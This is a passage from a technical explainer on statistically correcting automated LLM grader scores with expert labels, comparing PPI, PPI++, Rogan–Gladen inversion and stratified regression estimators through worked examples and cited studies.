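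This equivalence requires an unrestricted λ. The standard software for PPI++ keeps λ between 0 and 1, which is too narrow for a grader that compresses its scores, like the one above, which needs a slope of 1.2. Van der Laan and van der Laan compared the restricted weight with an unrestricted one at 30 combinations of dataset and sample size, using three public datasets, and the unrestricted weight had the lower error in 29.

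Fitting the slope on the same labels that enter the average also introduces a small bias. The analyst can remove it by leaving each item out of the fit for the line applied to that item. In simulations with 20 to 1,200 labels, this reduced the typical error of the linear correction by at most 2%. The plain fitted line seems good enough for most purposes, though the usual confidence intervals deserve some caution with only 20 labels.

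### One example, four estimates

The Rogan–Gladen estimator fits the same pattern. Within the audit set, the grader's pass rate equals (1 − q0) + J × (audit mean of Y) exactly, if q0 and J are the values estimated from that set. Substituting this into the formula for θ gives

audit mean of Y + (1/J) × (pass rate over all items − pass rate over the audit set).

So all four estimators adjust the experts' average by the same difference and disagree only about its weight, c. With unlimited graded items and n expert labels, the variance is

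[ Var(Y) + c² Var(Z) − 2c Cov(Y, Z) ] / n.

In this example, the grader has q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, the true pass rate is 0.6, and the audit covers 100 items. The grader's pass rate is 0.66. Var(Y) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, Var(Z) is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244, and the covariance is J × Var(Y) = 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144.

| Estimator | Weight c | Variance × 100 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0 | 0.240 | 0.049 |
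| PPI++ or fitted line | 0.64 | 0.148 | 0.038 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.176 | 0.042 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 0.383 | 0.062 |

The separate variance formula for Rogan–Gladen also gives 0.062 when the audit set has 60 good and 40 bad answers. Combining 10,000 grader verdicts with 100 expert labels by inversion therefore gives a less precise estimate here than using the 100 labels alone.

### What inversion discards

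Suppose 60 of the 100 audited answers are good, and the grader passed 61 of the 100, compared with 66% of all items. The 5-point gap could arise because the audit set happens to contain a smaller share of good answers than the whole evaluation, or because the grader happened to be stricter with these 100 answers than it usually is.

In random samples of 100, differences in the share of good answers account for only 38% of the variance in the grader's pass rate. Chance in the grader's verdicts accounts for the other 62%, so it is the more likely cause of the gap. Inversion assigns the whole gap to a shortage of good answers. Since a difference of 1 point in the true pass rate moves the grader's pass rate by only 0.6 points, the shortage would have to be 8 points, which gives an estimate of 0.68. PPI++ in effect assigns 38% of the gap to a shortage of good answers and gives 0.63. PPI gives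 0.65.

The audit set provides an estimate of how often the grader errs and, because it is a random sample, a direct estimate of how many answers are good. The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses only the error rates from the audit set. In this example, PPI++ is equivalent to a weighted average of the experts' own estimate (weight 0.62) and the Rogan–Gladen estimate (weight 0.38). These weights minimise the variance of the combination.

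The weight on inversion is r², the squared correlation between verdicts and labels. The variance formula implies that inversion is more precise than the expert labels alone only if r² is above one half. Lee and colleagues derive the same limit in terms of q1, q0 and θ. A grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both to reach this limit at a true pass rate of one half, and more at any other rate. With 90% on both, inversion is more precise than the expert labels alone for true pass rates between about 17% and 83%.

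Seven language models were placed on this scale using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. None passed the limit, although Claude Opus 4.6 and other strong models came closer. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did pass it on AlpacaEval, another test that compares answers. Whether inversion is worth using therefore depends on the task as much as on the grader.

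### Comparisons in simulation and on real votes

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these estimators for pass/fail graders in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest large-sample variance that verdicts and labels allow without further assumptions. Estimating θ, q1 and q0 together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable, reaches the same variance. So the instrument model itself doesn't make inversion imprecise, because fitting the model to all the data, including the share of good answers in the audit set, loses no large-sample precision.

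Chen and colleagues also prove that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect. This is because PPI's weight of 1 always lies between the best weight, which is the regression slope, and the weight that inversion uses, which is 1/J. The slope for a pass/fail grader is the difference between two proportions, so it cannot exceed 1, and 1/J is never below 1.

The simulations used 2,000 items, of which 20, 100 or 200 had expert labels. PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those of PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. With 20 labels, the audit set sometimes contained only about three good answers, and the estimate of q1 was then typically off by 0.3. All the corrected intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, except that the Rogan–Gladen intervals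 could contain it more often.

For real data, Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They treated a random 10% of the votes as the audit set and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge all the answers. Over 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals were as follows.

| Estimator | Interval width for the win rate |
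|---|---|
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

An interval 0.76 wide barely narrows down a win rate. The graders were weak, with estimates of J between 0.14 and 0.46, and inversion performs worst with weak graders.

Chen and colleagues do not report intervals computed from the human votes alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes give a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide when the win rate is near one half. So even PPI++ probably gained little or nothing over using the human votes alone, and its advantage over the other corrections came mainly from giving poor verdicts little weight.

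*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes the calibration-based approach in its ICML lay summary as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels. The paper's proofs assume that the audit set is a random sample of the items under evaluation, and the ranking can reverse when it is not.

### What inversion makes possible

Suppose a developer applies last month's audit set, in which 60% of the answers were good, to a new system whose answers are 90% good. If the grader's error rates are unchanged, the grader passes 84% of the new answers. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.90, which is correct. PPI subtracts the old average error of 0.06 and gives 0.78. The old regression line gives 0.72. Both are too low because they rely on how common good answers were in the old audit set. That information makes them more precise when the audit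 set comes from the right population.

Lee and colleagues tested this in simulation by fixing the evaluation's true pass rate at 0.5 and varying the audit set's rate from 0.25 to 0.75. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimator remained unbiased throughout. They consider differences between the two rates common in practice, because labelled sets are expensive and stay in use for a long time as new answers arrive.

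For the same reason, inversion allows the mix of good and bad answers in the audit set to be chosen deliberately. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set, then deciding how many more answers of each kind to collect. The benefit depends on the case. In the worked example, the best mix is close to half and half and lowers the standard error only from 0.062 to 0.061.

Reuse assumes that q1 and q0 stay the same, and a new system can break that assumption by writing longer answers or making mistakes that are harder to spot. Regression corrections can also remain valid in a new population, but the analyst has to check. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) do this in *Causal Judge Evaluation* by labelling a small sample from each new population and testing whether the corrected scores are still right on average.

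## How is a separate correction fitted in each stratum?

The stratified method fits one regression correction per stratum, using only that stratum's expert labels, and then averages the corrected strata according to their size. The steps are:

1. Divide the evaluation items into strata and compute each stratum's share w_k of all items.
2. Choose a number of labels n_k for each stratum, draw that many of its items at random, and have experts label them.
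3. In each stratum, fit the regression correction a_k + b_k Z by least squares to the audited items.
4. Apply this line to every score in the stratum and take the average.
5. Multiply each stratum's corrected mean by w_k and add up the results.
6. Multiply the variance of each corrected mean by w_k² and add these up too. The square root of the sum is the standard error.

As with a single fitted line, steps 3 and 4 amount to adjusting the experts' average, now within stratum k:

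m_k = audit mean of Y + b_k × (score mean over the whole stratum − score mean over its audited items)

The estimate for the whole evaluation is Σ w_k m_k, and its variance is

Σ w_k² (1 − n_k/N_k) s_k² / n_k,

where N_k is the number of items in the stratum and s_k² is the variance of Y − b_k Z, the part of the expert label that the line leaves unexplained. The variances simply add because the draw in one stratum has no influence on the draw in another. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, give this formula as exact for slopes chosen without looking at the labels. For slopes fitted to the same labels it is an approximation, which gets worse as n_k shrinks.

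Evaluation items usually come with categories that can serve as strata. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) lists domain, language, query type and user segment, and notes that a grader may be reliable on arithmetic but less reliable on code execution. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) lets the strata depend on anything observed before the experts start labeling, including the grader's own scores.

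The weights in step 5 must be each stratum's share of the evaluation, not of the audit set. Teams often have good reason to label some strata more heavily than others, and the formula allows this because it corrects each stratum separately before averaging.

Sometimes the labels already exist because someone drew a random audit set from the whole evaluation before anyone defined strata. Survey statisticians divide such a sample into strata after it is drawn, which they call post-stratification. The formula for the estimate stays the same, but chance determines the number of labels in each stratum, n_k, and a small stratum may have none.

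### An example with three strata

A developer's evaluation consists of 50% factual answers, 30% long-form answers and 20% code. The grader and the experts both score answers from 0 to 10. The first five rows of the table are the inputs, and the last two are derived from them.

| | Factual | Long-form | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share w_k | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Grader's mean, all items | 7.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
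| Grader's mean, audited items | 6.8 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| Experts' mean, audited items | 6.6 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Slope b_k | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Intercept a_k | 0.48 | 2.62 | 2.25 |
| Corrected mean | 6.78 | 5.82 | 6.45 |

The automated grader scored the audited factual answers 0.2 points lower than factual answers in general, so the experts probably saw slightly weaker answers than average. The correction multiplies this gap by the stratum's slope of 0.9 and raises the experts' average from 6.6 to 6.78. In the long-form stratum, the audited answers scored 0.2 points above the stratum's average, but the slope is 0.4, so the experts' average falls by 0.08. The audited code answers scored half a point below their stratum's average, which adds 0.35 to the experts' average.

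The overall estimate is 0.5 × 6.78 + 0.3 × 5.82 + 0.2 × 6.45 = 6.43, compared with a raw average of 7.10 for the grader's scores. Most of the gap comes from the long-form answers, which the grader overrates by about 2.2 points. It overrates factual answers by about 0.2 and underrates code by nearly half a point.

For the standard error, suppose the experts labelled 100 answers, split 50, 30 and 20, and the labels scatter around the three lines with standard deviations of 1.0, 1.8 and 1.2 points. If the evaluation is large, the variance is

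0.25 × 1.00/50 + 0.09 × 3.24/30 + 0.04 × 1.44/20 = 0.0050 + 0.0097 + 0.0029 = 0.0176,

and the standard error is 0.13. The long-form answers make up 30% of the evaluation and cause 55% of the variance. That is a reason to move some labels there, although how much such reallocation saves in practice is a separate question.

### The same estimator in survey sampling and in PPI

Survey statisticians call this the separate regression estimator. The numerical software library IMSL includes a routine for it that follows chapters 6 and 7 of Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* (1977). The routine offers a choice between the separate estimator and a combined one, which uses one slope for all strata. *On Regression Estimators for Different Stratified Sampling Schemes* (2017) also compares these two types. Users of the routine can also set the slopes in advance, and a preset slope of 1 gives the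 plain shift in each stratum.

The method entered the evaluation of language models as stratified PPI. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, start from the observation that a grader may judge answers to "What is the capital of France?" well and answers to a question about the best way to cook a hamburger badly. They therefore run PPI++ within each stratum, with a separate weight for the grader's scores, and combine the results by share. The best weight has the same form as in ordinary PPI++, computed within stratum k:

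λ_k = Cov(Y, Z) / [(1 + n_k/U_k) Var(Z)],

where U_k is the number of items in the stratum that have only a grader score. When U_k is large, λ_k is the regression slope b_k.

Fisch and colleagues prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid for any fixed division into strata, however good or bad the grader is, as long as each stratum has a large number of labels. Merad and colleagues, whose open-source library GLIDE includes the method, advise having about 50 labels per stratum before relying on the usual normal approximation. With fewer labels, they recommend the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data.

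Merad and colleagues went below this number in their own case study, which used 568 conversations between users and an AI assistant in five domains, including finance and programming. Experts had judged 52.5% of the conversations risky, while the grader flagged 65.5%. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels, leaving an average of 20 per domain. The stratified intervals for the overall rate still contained the true value about as often as they should, since the overall estimate draws on all 100 labels. An interval for a single domain should be trusted less because it is based on only about 20.

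### One line, one slope or separate lines

An analyst can fit one slope for all strata instead of a separate slope for each. With K strata, a single line for all items has two coefficients, a common slope with separate intercepts has K + 1, and fully separate lines have 2K. The next table applies all three to the example, along with the plain shift. It assumes that the grader's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 within each stratum. The standard errors in the first two rows are for an audit set drawn at random from the whole evaluation, and those in the last two are for one drawn stratum by stratum.

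| Correction | Factual | Long-form | Code | Overall | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shift | 6.33 | 7.33 | 5.33 | 6.43 | 0.181 |
| One line | 6.31 | 6.78 | 5.84 | 6.36 | 0.155 |
| Common slope, separate intercepts | 6.74 | 5.76 | 6.46 | 6.39 | 0.137 |
| Separate lines | 6.78 | 5.82 | 6.45 | 6.43 | 0.133 |

The four overall estimates differ by at most 0.07 points, about half the smallest standard error. A random audit set contains the strata in roughly the right proportions, so a single correction gives each stratum's error about the right weight. Anyone who needs only the average of this one evaluation can use a single correction without worrying about bias. Fitting a separate line in each stratum makes the estimate more precise here, with 27% less variance than fitting a single line.

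Most of that gain comes from the intercepts. Replacing the single line with lines that share a slope but have separate intercepts cuts the variance by 22%. Letting the slopes differ as well adds only a little more, even though slopes of 0.9 and 0.4 are far apart. An intercept that is wrong by two points shifts every item in its stratum by two points, but a slope affects an average only to the extent that the audited items scored differently from the rest of their stratum. In a random sample, that difference is usually small.

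The standard errors in the table also leave out the variance added by estimating the slopes. With 50, 30 and 20 labels in the three strata, estimating three slopes instead of one adds about 3% to the variance, by the usual approximation for normally distributed scores. This cancels nearly half of the advantage of separate slopes. With separate lines, the small bias from fitting a slope also depends on the number of labels in each stratum rather than the total. If the bias has the same sign in every stratum, averaging over the strata does not remove it.

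In tests on human preferences between AI answers, Liu and colleagues divided each group of items into ten narrow bands of grader score. Fitting a separate slope in each band made the mean squared error 3 to 9% larger than using no slope, while a line shared by all ten bands changed it by less than 1%. Score bands are an extreme case, because scores hardly vary within a band and leave little for a slope to explain. A common slope with separate intercepts seems the better default unless every stratum has plenty of labels or there are strong signs that the slopes differ.

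### Results for each stratum

A single correction does badly when results are broken down by stratum. In the example, both the single shift and the single line rank long-form answers first, but the experts consider them the weakest of the three. The single line has a slope of 0.47, which is too flat to be a reasonable compromise between the strata's own lines, whose common slope is 0.71. The long-form stratum flattens the single line because it combines the highest grader scores with the lowest expert marks.

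Adding expert labels does not remove the error that a pooled correction can leave in a comparison between groups. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows this for two groups, such as students who did and did not take a writing course, with essays scored by a machine. Let δ_0 and δ_1 be the average of Y − Z in the two groups. If the analyst corrects both groups by the same pooled amount, that amount cancels when one group's mean is subtracted from the other's. The estimated difference is then off by δ_0 − δ_1, however large the audit set is.

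In the example, the grader scored the audited factual answers 0.2 points too high and the audited long-form answers 2.3 points too high. Long-form answers appear to be 1.0 point better than factual answers after a single shift is applied to all scores, but they are 1.1 points worse after each stratum is shifted separately. This 2.1-point change is the difference between the grader's errors in the two strata (2.3 − 0.2).

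A pooled shift therefore does not correct a comparison between groups. Mozer says the bias is even larger when a researcher skips the correction and uses the machine's score wherever a label is missing, but the paper's own formula implies the opposite. If experts have labelled the same fraction f of each group, the bias without the correction is (1 − f)(δ_0 − δ_1), which is slightly smaller than with a pooled shift.

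Mozer recommends correcting each group with its own labels. Survey statisticians do this routinely, but according to Mozer it is seldom recommended in the PPI literature. Similarly, in a comparison of two AI systems, if the grader favours one system's style, each system has to be its own stratum or at least have its own intercept.

### When stratifying gains nothing

Fisch and colleagues compare stratified PPI with ordinary PPI++ when every stratum uses the same weight λ and receives labels in proportion to its size. In large samples, stratifying then never increases the variance, and it reduces the variance unless all strata have the same average expert label and the same average grader score.

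Mozer and colleagues give what seems to be a different condition. In their analysis, the benefit of stratifying depends on whether the grader's average error differs between strata, and it "does not matter" whether the outcomes do. Suppose experts give average marks of 4 and 8 in two strata, and the grader gives 5 and 9. Stratifying should help under the first condition because the averages differ, but not under the second, because the grader's average is 1 point too high in both strata.

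Fisch and colleagues treat the graded items as a sample from a larger population, so by chance the sample may contain too many items from the high-scoring stratum. Stratifying prevents this. Mozer and colleagues, who fix the slope at 1, assume that the machine has scored every item of interest, which leaves no such chance variation. The same is true for a team that grades its whole evaluation. For any common slope b, the condition then becomes that the average of Y − bZ is the same in every stratum. In the example with marks of 4 and 8, strata would then add nothing to the precision of a plain shift.

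In the three-stratum example, the grader's average errors on the audited items are 0.2, 2.3 and −0.6. Differences between these averages account for 37% of the variance of the grader's errors. If the developer uses a plain shift and draws the audit set in proportion to the strata, these differences add nothing to the variance of the estimate.

Stratifying can help even when the strata have equal averages, provided each stratum can have its own weight. Fisch and colleagues simulated two strata of equal size in which the grader's score was the true label plus a constant and some noise. When both strata had the same constant and the same noise, stratified and ordinary PPI++ performed alike. When only the noise differed, the stratified version gave clearly narrower intervals, because it could give the grader's scores a large weight where they were accurate and a small weight elsewhere. Ordinary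 PPI++ had to use one weight for both strata and was barely better than the human labels alone. The same happened when only the constants differed.

Unhelpful strata do little harm as long as they are few. Proportional allocation can't be exact with whole items, so the variance is very slightly higher than without strata if the errors are the same everywhere. In simulations with four strata and 1,000 documents, Mozer and colleagues found no visible loss in that case. However, they fixed the slope at 1 rather than estimating it in each stratum.

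### A changed mix

Suppose users ask for more long-form writing next month, and the strata's shares change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Within each stratum, the answers are as good as before and the grader scores them the same way. The grader's raw average still rises from 7.10 to 0.2 × 7.0 + 0.6 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.40.

If the developer keeps last month's overall shift of 0.67, the corrected average is 6.73. Weighting the three corrected means by the new shares gives

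0.2 × 6.78 + 0.6 × 5.82 + 0.2 × 6.45 = 6.14.

So with the old shift, the average appears to have risen by 0.3 points from last month's 6.43, when it has really fallen by 0.3. The overall shift was the average of the three strata's errors, weighted by last month's shares. With the new shares, the average error is 1.26 points instead of 0.67. The single line from the earlier table gives 6.50, which is somewhat better but also misses the decline. A common slope with separate intercepts gives 6.09, close to the estimate from fully separate lines.

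The single shift would be valid again if the developer drew a new random audit set from the new month's answers. Stratum corrections let the developer reuse the old labels, provided that only the mix of answers has changed. They do not correct for a change in how the grader treats long-form answers or in the kind of text those answers contain.

The old labels are also less well distributed for the new mix. Thirty long-form labels now represent 60% of the evaluation, so the standard error rises from 0.13 to 0.21. Labelling 30 more long-form answers would bring it down to 0.15. If the developer draws these answers from the new month, they can also use them for a first check on whether the old long-form line still fits.

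## How many expert labels do stratification and correction save?

The usual measure of the saving is the effective sample size, the number of expert labels that would give the same precision without the grader. Fisch and colleagues compute it as the number of human labels that would give an equally narrow confidence interval on their own.

In a single stratum, the average of n expert labels has variance Var(Y)/n. The regression correction replaces Var(Y) with the variance of Y − bZ. With the least-squares slope, this is

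Var(Y − bZ) = Var(Y) − Cov(Y, Z)² / Var(Z) = (1 − ρ²) Var(Y),

where ρ is the correlation of scores and labels within the stratum. The corrected average therefore has variance (1 − ρ²) Var(Y)/n, the same as an average of

n / (1 − ρ²)

expert labels without a grader. In other words, the grader saves a share ρ² of the labels. Because of the square, a moderate correlation saves little.

| Correlation ρ | Share of labels saved | 100 labels do the work of |
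|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 104 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 196 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 278 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 526 |

The formula assumes unlimited graded items. If only N items have a score beyond the n with expert labels, ρ² is multiplied by N/(N + n), which is close to 1 when N is much larger than n. In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) evaluated a search system with as few as 100 human-annotated queries and 10,000 unlabelled examples. The factor there is 0.99, so grading another 10,000 items would gain almost nothing.

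In the earlier example with three strata, ρ² is 0.65 for factual answers, 0.43 for code and 0.10 for long-form answers. With the correction, the 50 factual labels give as precise an estimate as 141 would without it, but the 30 long-form labels are equivalent to only 33. Over the whole evaluation, the correction cuts the variance by 41% compared with averaging the experts' marks in the same strata, so the 100 labels give the same precision as about 170 without it.

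### A strong grader and a weak one

Developers usually know a grader's agreement rate rather than its correlation. The correlation ρ equals 2 × agreement − 1 when the grader picks the better of two answers, each answer is equally likely to be the better one, and the grader errs equally often in both directions. A grader that agrees with the experts on 90% of such pairs has a ρ of 0.8, and 100 expert labels with correction give as precise an estimate as 278 without it. At 60% agreement, ρ is 0.2, and 100 labels with correction are equivalent to only 104 without it.

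The weak case occurs in practice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The test included only pairs where a researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale and was strongly confident after discussing both with a colleague. On these 92 pairs, the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. Baig and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so the conversion applies, at least roughly. A team using Fable 5 would save about 4% of its expert judgements on this kind of task.

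The 60% is based on 92 pairs, which gives it a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true saving could be anywhere from nothing to about 16%. The saving could also be smaller on ordinary pairs of proposals, where the preference is less clear.

Every other model that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance, including the one at 41%. In principle, a grader that reliably picks the worse proposal 60% of the time is as useful as one that picks the better proposal 60% of the time, because the fitted slope would be negative. But anyone relying on such a pattern should first confirm it on more pairs.

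Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the TASTE benchmark's labels 77% of the time, which gives a ρ of 0.54. So even a free second opinion from a qualified researcher would save only 29% of the labels. On tasks where experts often disagree, no grader can save a large share of the labels.

The conversion fails when good and bad answers are not equally common. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a grader passes 90% of the answers at random. The grader agrees with the experts 82% of the time and has no bias on average, but its ρ is 0, so it saves no expert labels.

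### A grader no better than the model it grades

Developers most need cheap evaluation for their newest models, which may be better at the task than any available grader. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for pass/fail evaluations, the saving in that case cannot exceed half the labels. Specifically, ρ² is at most one half if the grader's agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true pass rate θ.

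The reason is that at least half of the answers such a grader fails are good. If agreement is at most θ, the grader makes at least as many errors as there are bad answers. Its errors are the bad answers it passes and the good answers it fails, while the bad answers are those it passes and those it fails. Subtracting the bad answers it passes from both counts shows that it fails at least as many good answers as bad ones.

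The limit on ρ² follows in a few lines. Let d = 1 − θ be the share of bad answers, z the share that the grader fails, and u the share that are bad and that the grader fails. The covariance of verdicts and labels is u − dz. Since u is at most z/2, by the argument above, the covariance is at most z(1/2 − d). Since u is also at most d, the covariance is at most d(1 − z). If the covariance is positive, its square is at most the product of these two bounds, and dividing by the two variances, d(1 − d) and z(1 − z), gives

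ρ² ≤ (1/2 − d) / (1 − d) = 1 − 1/(2θ).

The effective sample size is therefore at most 2θn, a slightly stricter limit than a factor of two. For a model that answers 90% of questions correctly (θ = 0.9), 100 labels can give at most the precision of 180. A grader reaches this limit only if it marks every incorrect answer as wrong, along with an equal number of correct ones.

The theorem covers every unbiased estimator that uses only the verdicts and the labels, so a better correction formula cannot exceed its limit. It assumes that the analyst draws the labelled items uniformly at random and does not model how the errors depend on each item's content. It also assumes that the grader is no better at judging than the model is at answering. This is plausible when the grader answers a multiple-choice question itself and compares the results, but less plausible for tasks where checking is much easier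 than doing. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit for PPI++ rises to 2/ε if the grader makes ε times as many errors as the model. A grader with half as many errors could thus save up to three quarters of the labels.

They checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. The possible gain stayed below a factor of two, and often well below it on MMLU, except when leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the grader's stated probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, raising the gain to just above two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the slightly weaker Llama 3 70B. These models are now old, but the theorem depends on how the grader compares with the evaluated model, not on how capable either is.

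### Twice the labels on one dataset

Experiments have found savings of this size. Fisch and colleagues tested stratified PPI on three datasets, sorting the items in each by the grader's score and dividing them into up to ten strata. Their best-known result comes from Seahorse, a collection of machine-written summaries in several languages. People had judged whether the source document supported each of 2,727 summaries, and the grader was a language model trained to make the same judgment. With 300 human labels, the method's estimate was about as precise as one from 600 human labels alone.

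The doubling probably does not hold at every sample size. It requires an interval 29% narrower than the one from human labels alone. On Seahorse, the largest improvement over ordinary PPI++ that Fisch and colleagues describe is from 10% narrower to 20% narrower. A 20% narrower interval corresponds to a factor of 1.56. The largest improvements were from 20% to 30% on AttributedQA, which tests whether the documents that a system cites support its answers, and from 25% to 35% on a set of galaxy photographs graded by an image classifier.

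The baseline was also a plain random sample of human labels, and the stratified method differed from it in three ways. It drew a fixed number of labels from each band of scores, corrected the average with the scores, and sent more labels to the bands where the grader seemed uncertain. The overall gain does not show whether all three were necessary.

### Ten bins leave little to correct

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues measured the three parts separately on collections in which every item already had a human label. In each simulated evaluation, the procedure had access to all of the grader's scores but only to the human labels for the items it selected. They compared its estimate with the average of all the human labels, and repeated the sampling thousands of times.

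| Collection | Size | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 pairs | Which of two answers is better |
| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 pairs | Whether a GPT-4 model beats its opponent |
| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 pairs | Which of two answers is better, in four task groups |
| AttributedQA | 1,000 answers from each of 19 systems | Whether the cited evidence supports the answer |

Two language models, from the Mistral and Qwen families, graded the three preference collections. A further target was the difference between GPT-4's results against two groups of opponents in Chatbot Arena, which brought the number of preference tests to eight. AttributedQA came with automatic scores. In the main experiments, the procedures could obtain labels for a quarter of the items.

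As a deliberately simple benchmark, Liu and colleagues sorted each group's items into ten equal bins by score, drew labels from the bins in proportion to their size, and averaged the human labels. The scores determined which items people labelled but did not enter the estimate.

Grouping items into bins by grader score was enough to capture most of the grader's benefit. Without score bins, the mean squared error was 7 to 62% higher on the preference tests and more than twice as high for many AttributedQA systems. In the preference test where bins helped most, HelpSteer3 with the Qwen grader, a sample without bins would need about 40% more labels to match the binned one. Randomly shuffling the scores before forming the bins removed the advantage, so it came from the information in the scores.

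Adding a linear correction then reduced the squared error by only 1.00 to 5.27%, even with the best possible slope in each bin. The researchers could calculate those slopes only because they had all the human labels. In a real evaluation, they would have to estimate the slopes, and the noise in those estimates can cancel a gain that small.

The correction worked well without bins. The table shows the squared error on the eight preference tests after a linear correction, as a fraction of the error of the plain human average with the same bins.

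| Score bins per group | Squared error after correction |
|---|---|
| 1 (no binning) | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.99 to 1.01 |

Correction without binning cut the error by 5 to 38%, and binning without correction cut it by 7 to 38%. The two methods achieve nearly the same gain, and using both helps little more than using either alone.

The two methods overlap because both deal with audit sets that, by chance, contain too many high-scoring or low-scoring items. Stratification prevents most of this imbalance by sampling proportionally from every score bin, while the correction adjusts for it after the experts have labelled the items.

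In a simple case, linear correction can remove little of the variance left after stratifying by score. Suppose scores spread evenly from 0 to 10 and a straight line in the score explains half the variance of the expert labels, so ρ² is 0.5. With ten bins, each one point wide, the scores within a bin have a hundredth of the variance of all the scores. Differences between bins no longer contribute to the error. The variance left within bins is the unexplained half plus a hundredth of the explained half, or 0.505 of the original variance. The best linear correction can remove only the 0.005, which is 1% of what is left. With five bins it could remove about 4%.

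This is also why the correlation in the formula for the effective sample size has to be the one within a stratum. In the example, ρ is 0.71 over all items but only 0.1 within a bin. Someone who used 0.71 after binning would expect the correction to double the effective sample size, when it would add only 1%.

The result applies to strata built from the scores. Scores still vary a lot within strata based on topic or type of task, so correction can help there, as in the three-stratum example, where it cut the variance by 41%. Correction also makes sense when the experts have already labelled a random sample and a new one can't be drawn by score. But a team that has the scores before labelling begins can get most of the benefit by drawing the sample by score, without estimating a slope. Liu and colleagues recommend starting this way and suggest five to ten bins, or fewer if the budget is small.

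### Sharing the labels among strata

The remaining choice is how many labels each stratum gets. Let s_k be the standard deviation, within stratum k, of whatever the estimate averages: Y itself for a plain human average, or Y − b_k Z after a correction. In a large evaluation the variance is Σ w_k² s_k² / n_k. One more label in stratum k lowers it by

w_k² s_k² / (n_k (n_k + 1)).

An allocation is best when no label would be more useful in another stratum, so these reductions must be about equal. That happens when n_k is proportional to w_k s_k:

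n_k = n × w_k s_k / Σ w_j s_j.

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. Large strata and strata with widely scattered values get more labels.

In the three-stratum example, the scatter around the lines is 1.0 points for factual answers, 1.8 for long-form answers and 1.2 for code. Neyman allocation gives these strata 39, 42 and 19 labels, compared with 50, 30 and 20 under proportional allocation. This reduces the variance by only 7%, even though the scatter in one stratum is nearly twice that in another. Without the correction, the best split would be 49, 33 and 18, which is almost proportional. The best allocation depends on the estimator, so a team should choose the two together.

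But nobody knows s_k before the experts start work, so Fisch and colleagues proposed estimating it from the grader's confidence, expressed as the probability that each answer is acceptable. If these probabilities average 0.5 in a stratum, the rule predicts that the labels there will vary a great deal. If they average 0.99, it predicts that nearly all the labels will be the same and assigns few experts to that stratum.

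Liu and colleagues tested a version of this rule with the plain human average in ten score bins. Their version lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems compared with proportional allocation, but the change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. On the preference tests, it ranged from a 7% reduction to a 4% increase.

For the system with the largest reduction, every answer in the five lowest bins had received the same human verdict, so a few labels were enough there, and the rule moved the rest to bins where the verdicts differed. For the system with the largest increase, the grader rated the answers in the top bin almost certain to be acceptable, but people had accepted only 77% of them. The rule cut that bin's quota from 25 labels to 5, which raised the bin's contribution to the variance more than sixfold.

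Giving a stratum too many labels wastes a few of them, but giving it too few can cause most of the error in the whole estimate. An overconfident grader leads to the second mistake. When Liu and colleagues made the graders' probabilities more extreme, the squared error rose in 26 of 27 tests. Making the probabilities less extreme lowered the error in 20 tests and brought the quotas closer to proportional in 25. The tests could not separate the effect of more even quotas from that of more accurate probabilities.

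For many evaluations, optimizing the quotas gains little. With perfect knowledge of the scatter in every bin, the best possible quotas would have reduced the squared error by only 1 to 3% on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, but by 8 to 11% on HelpSteer3 and 8 to 69% on AttributedQA.

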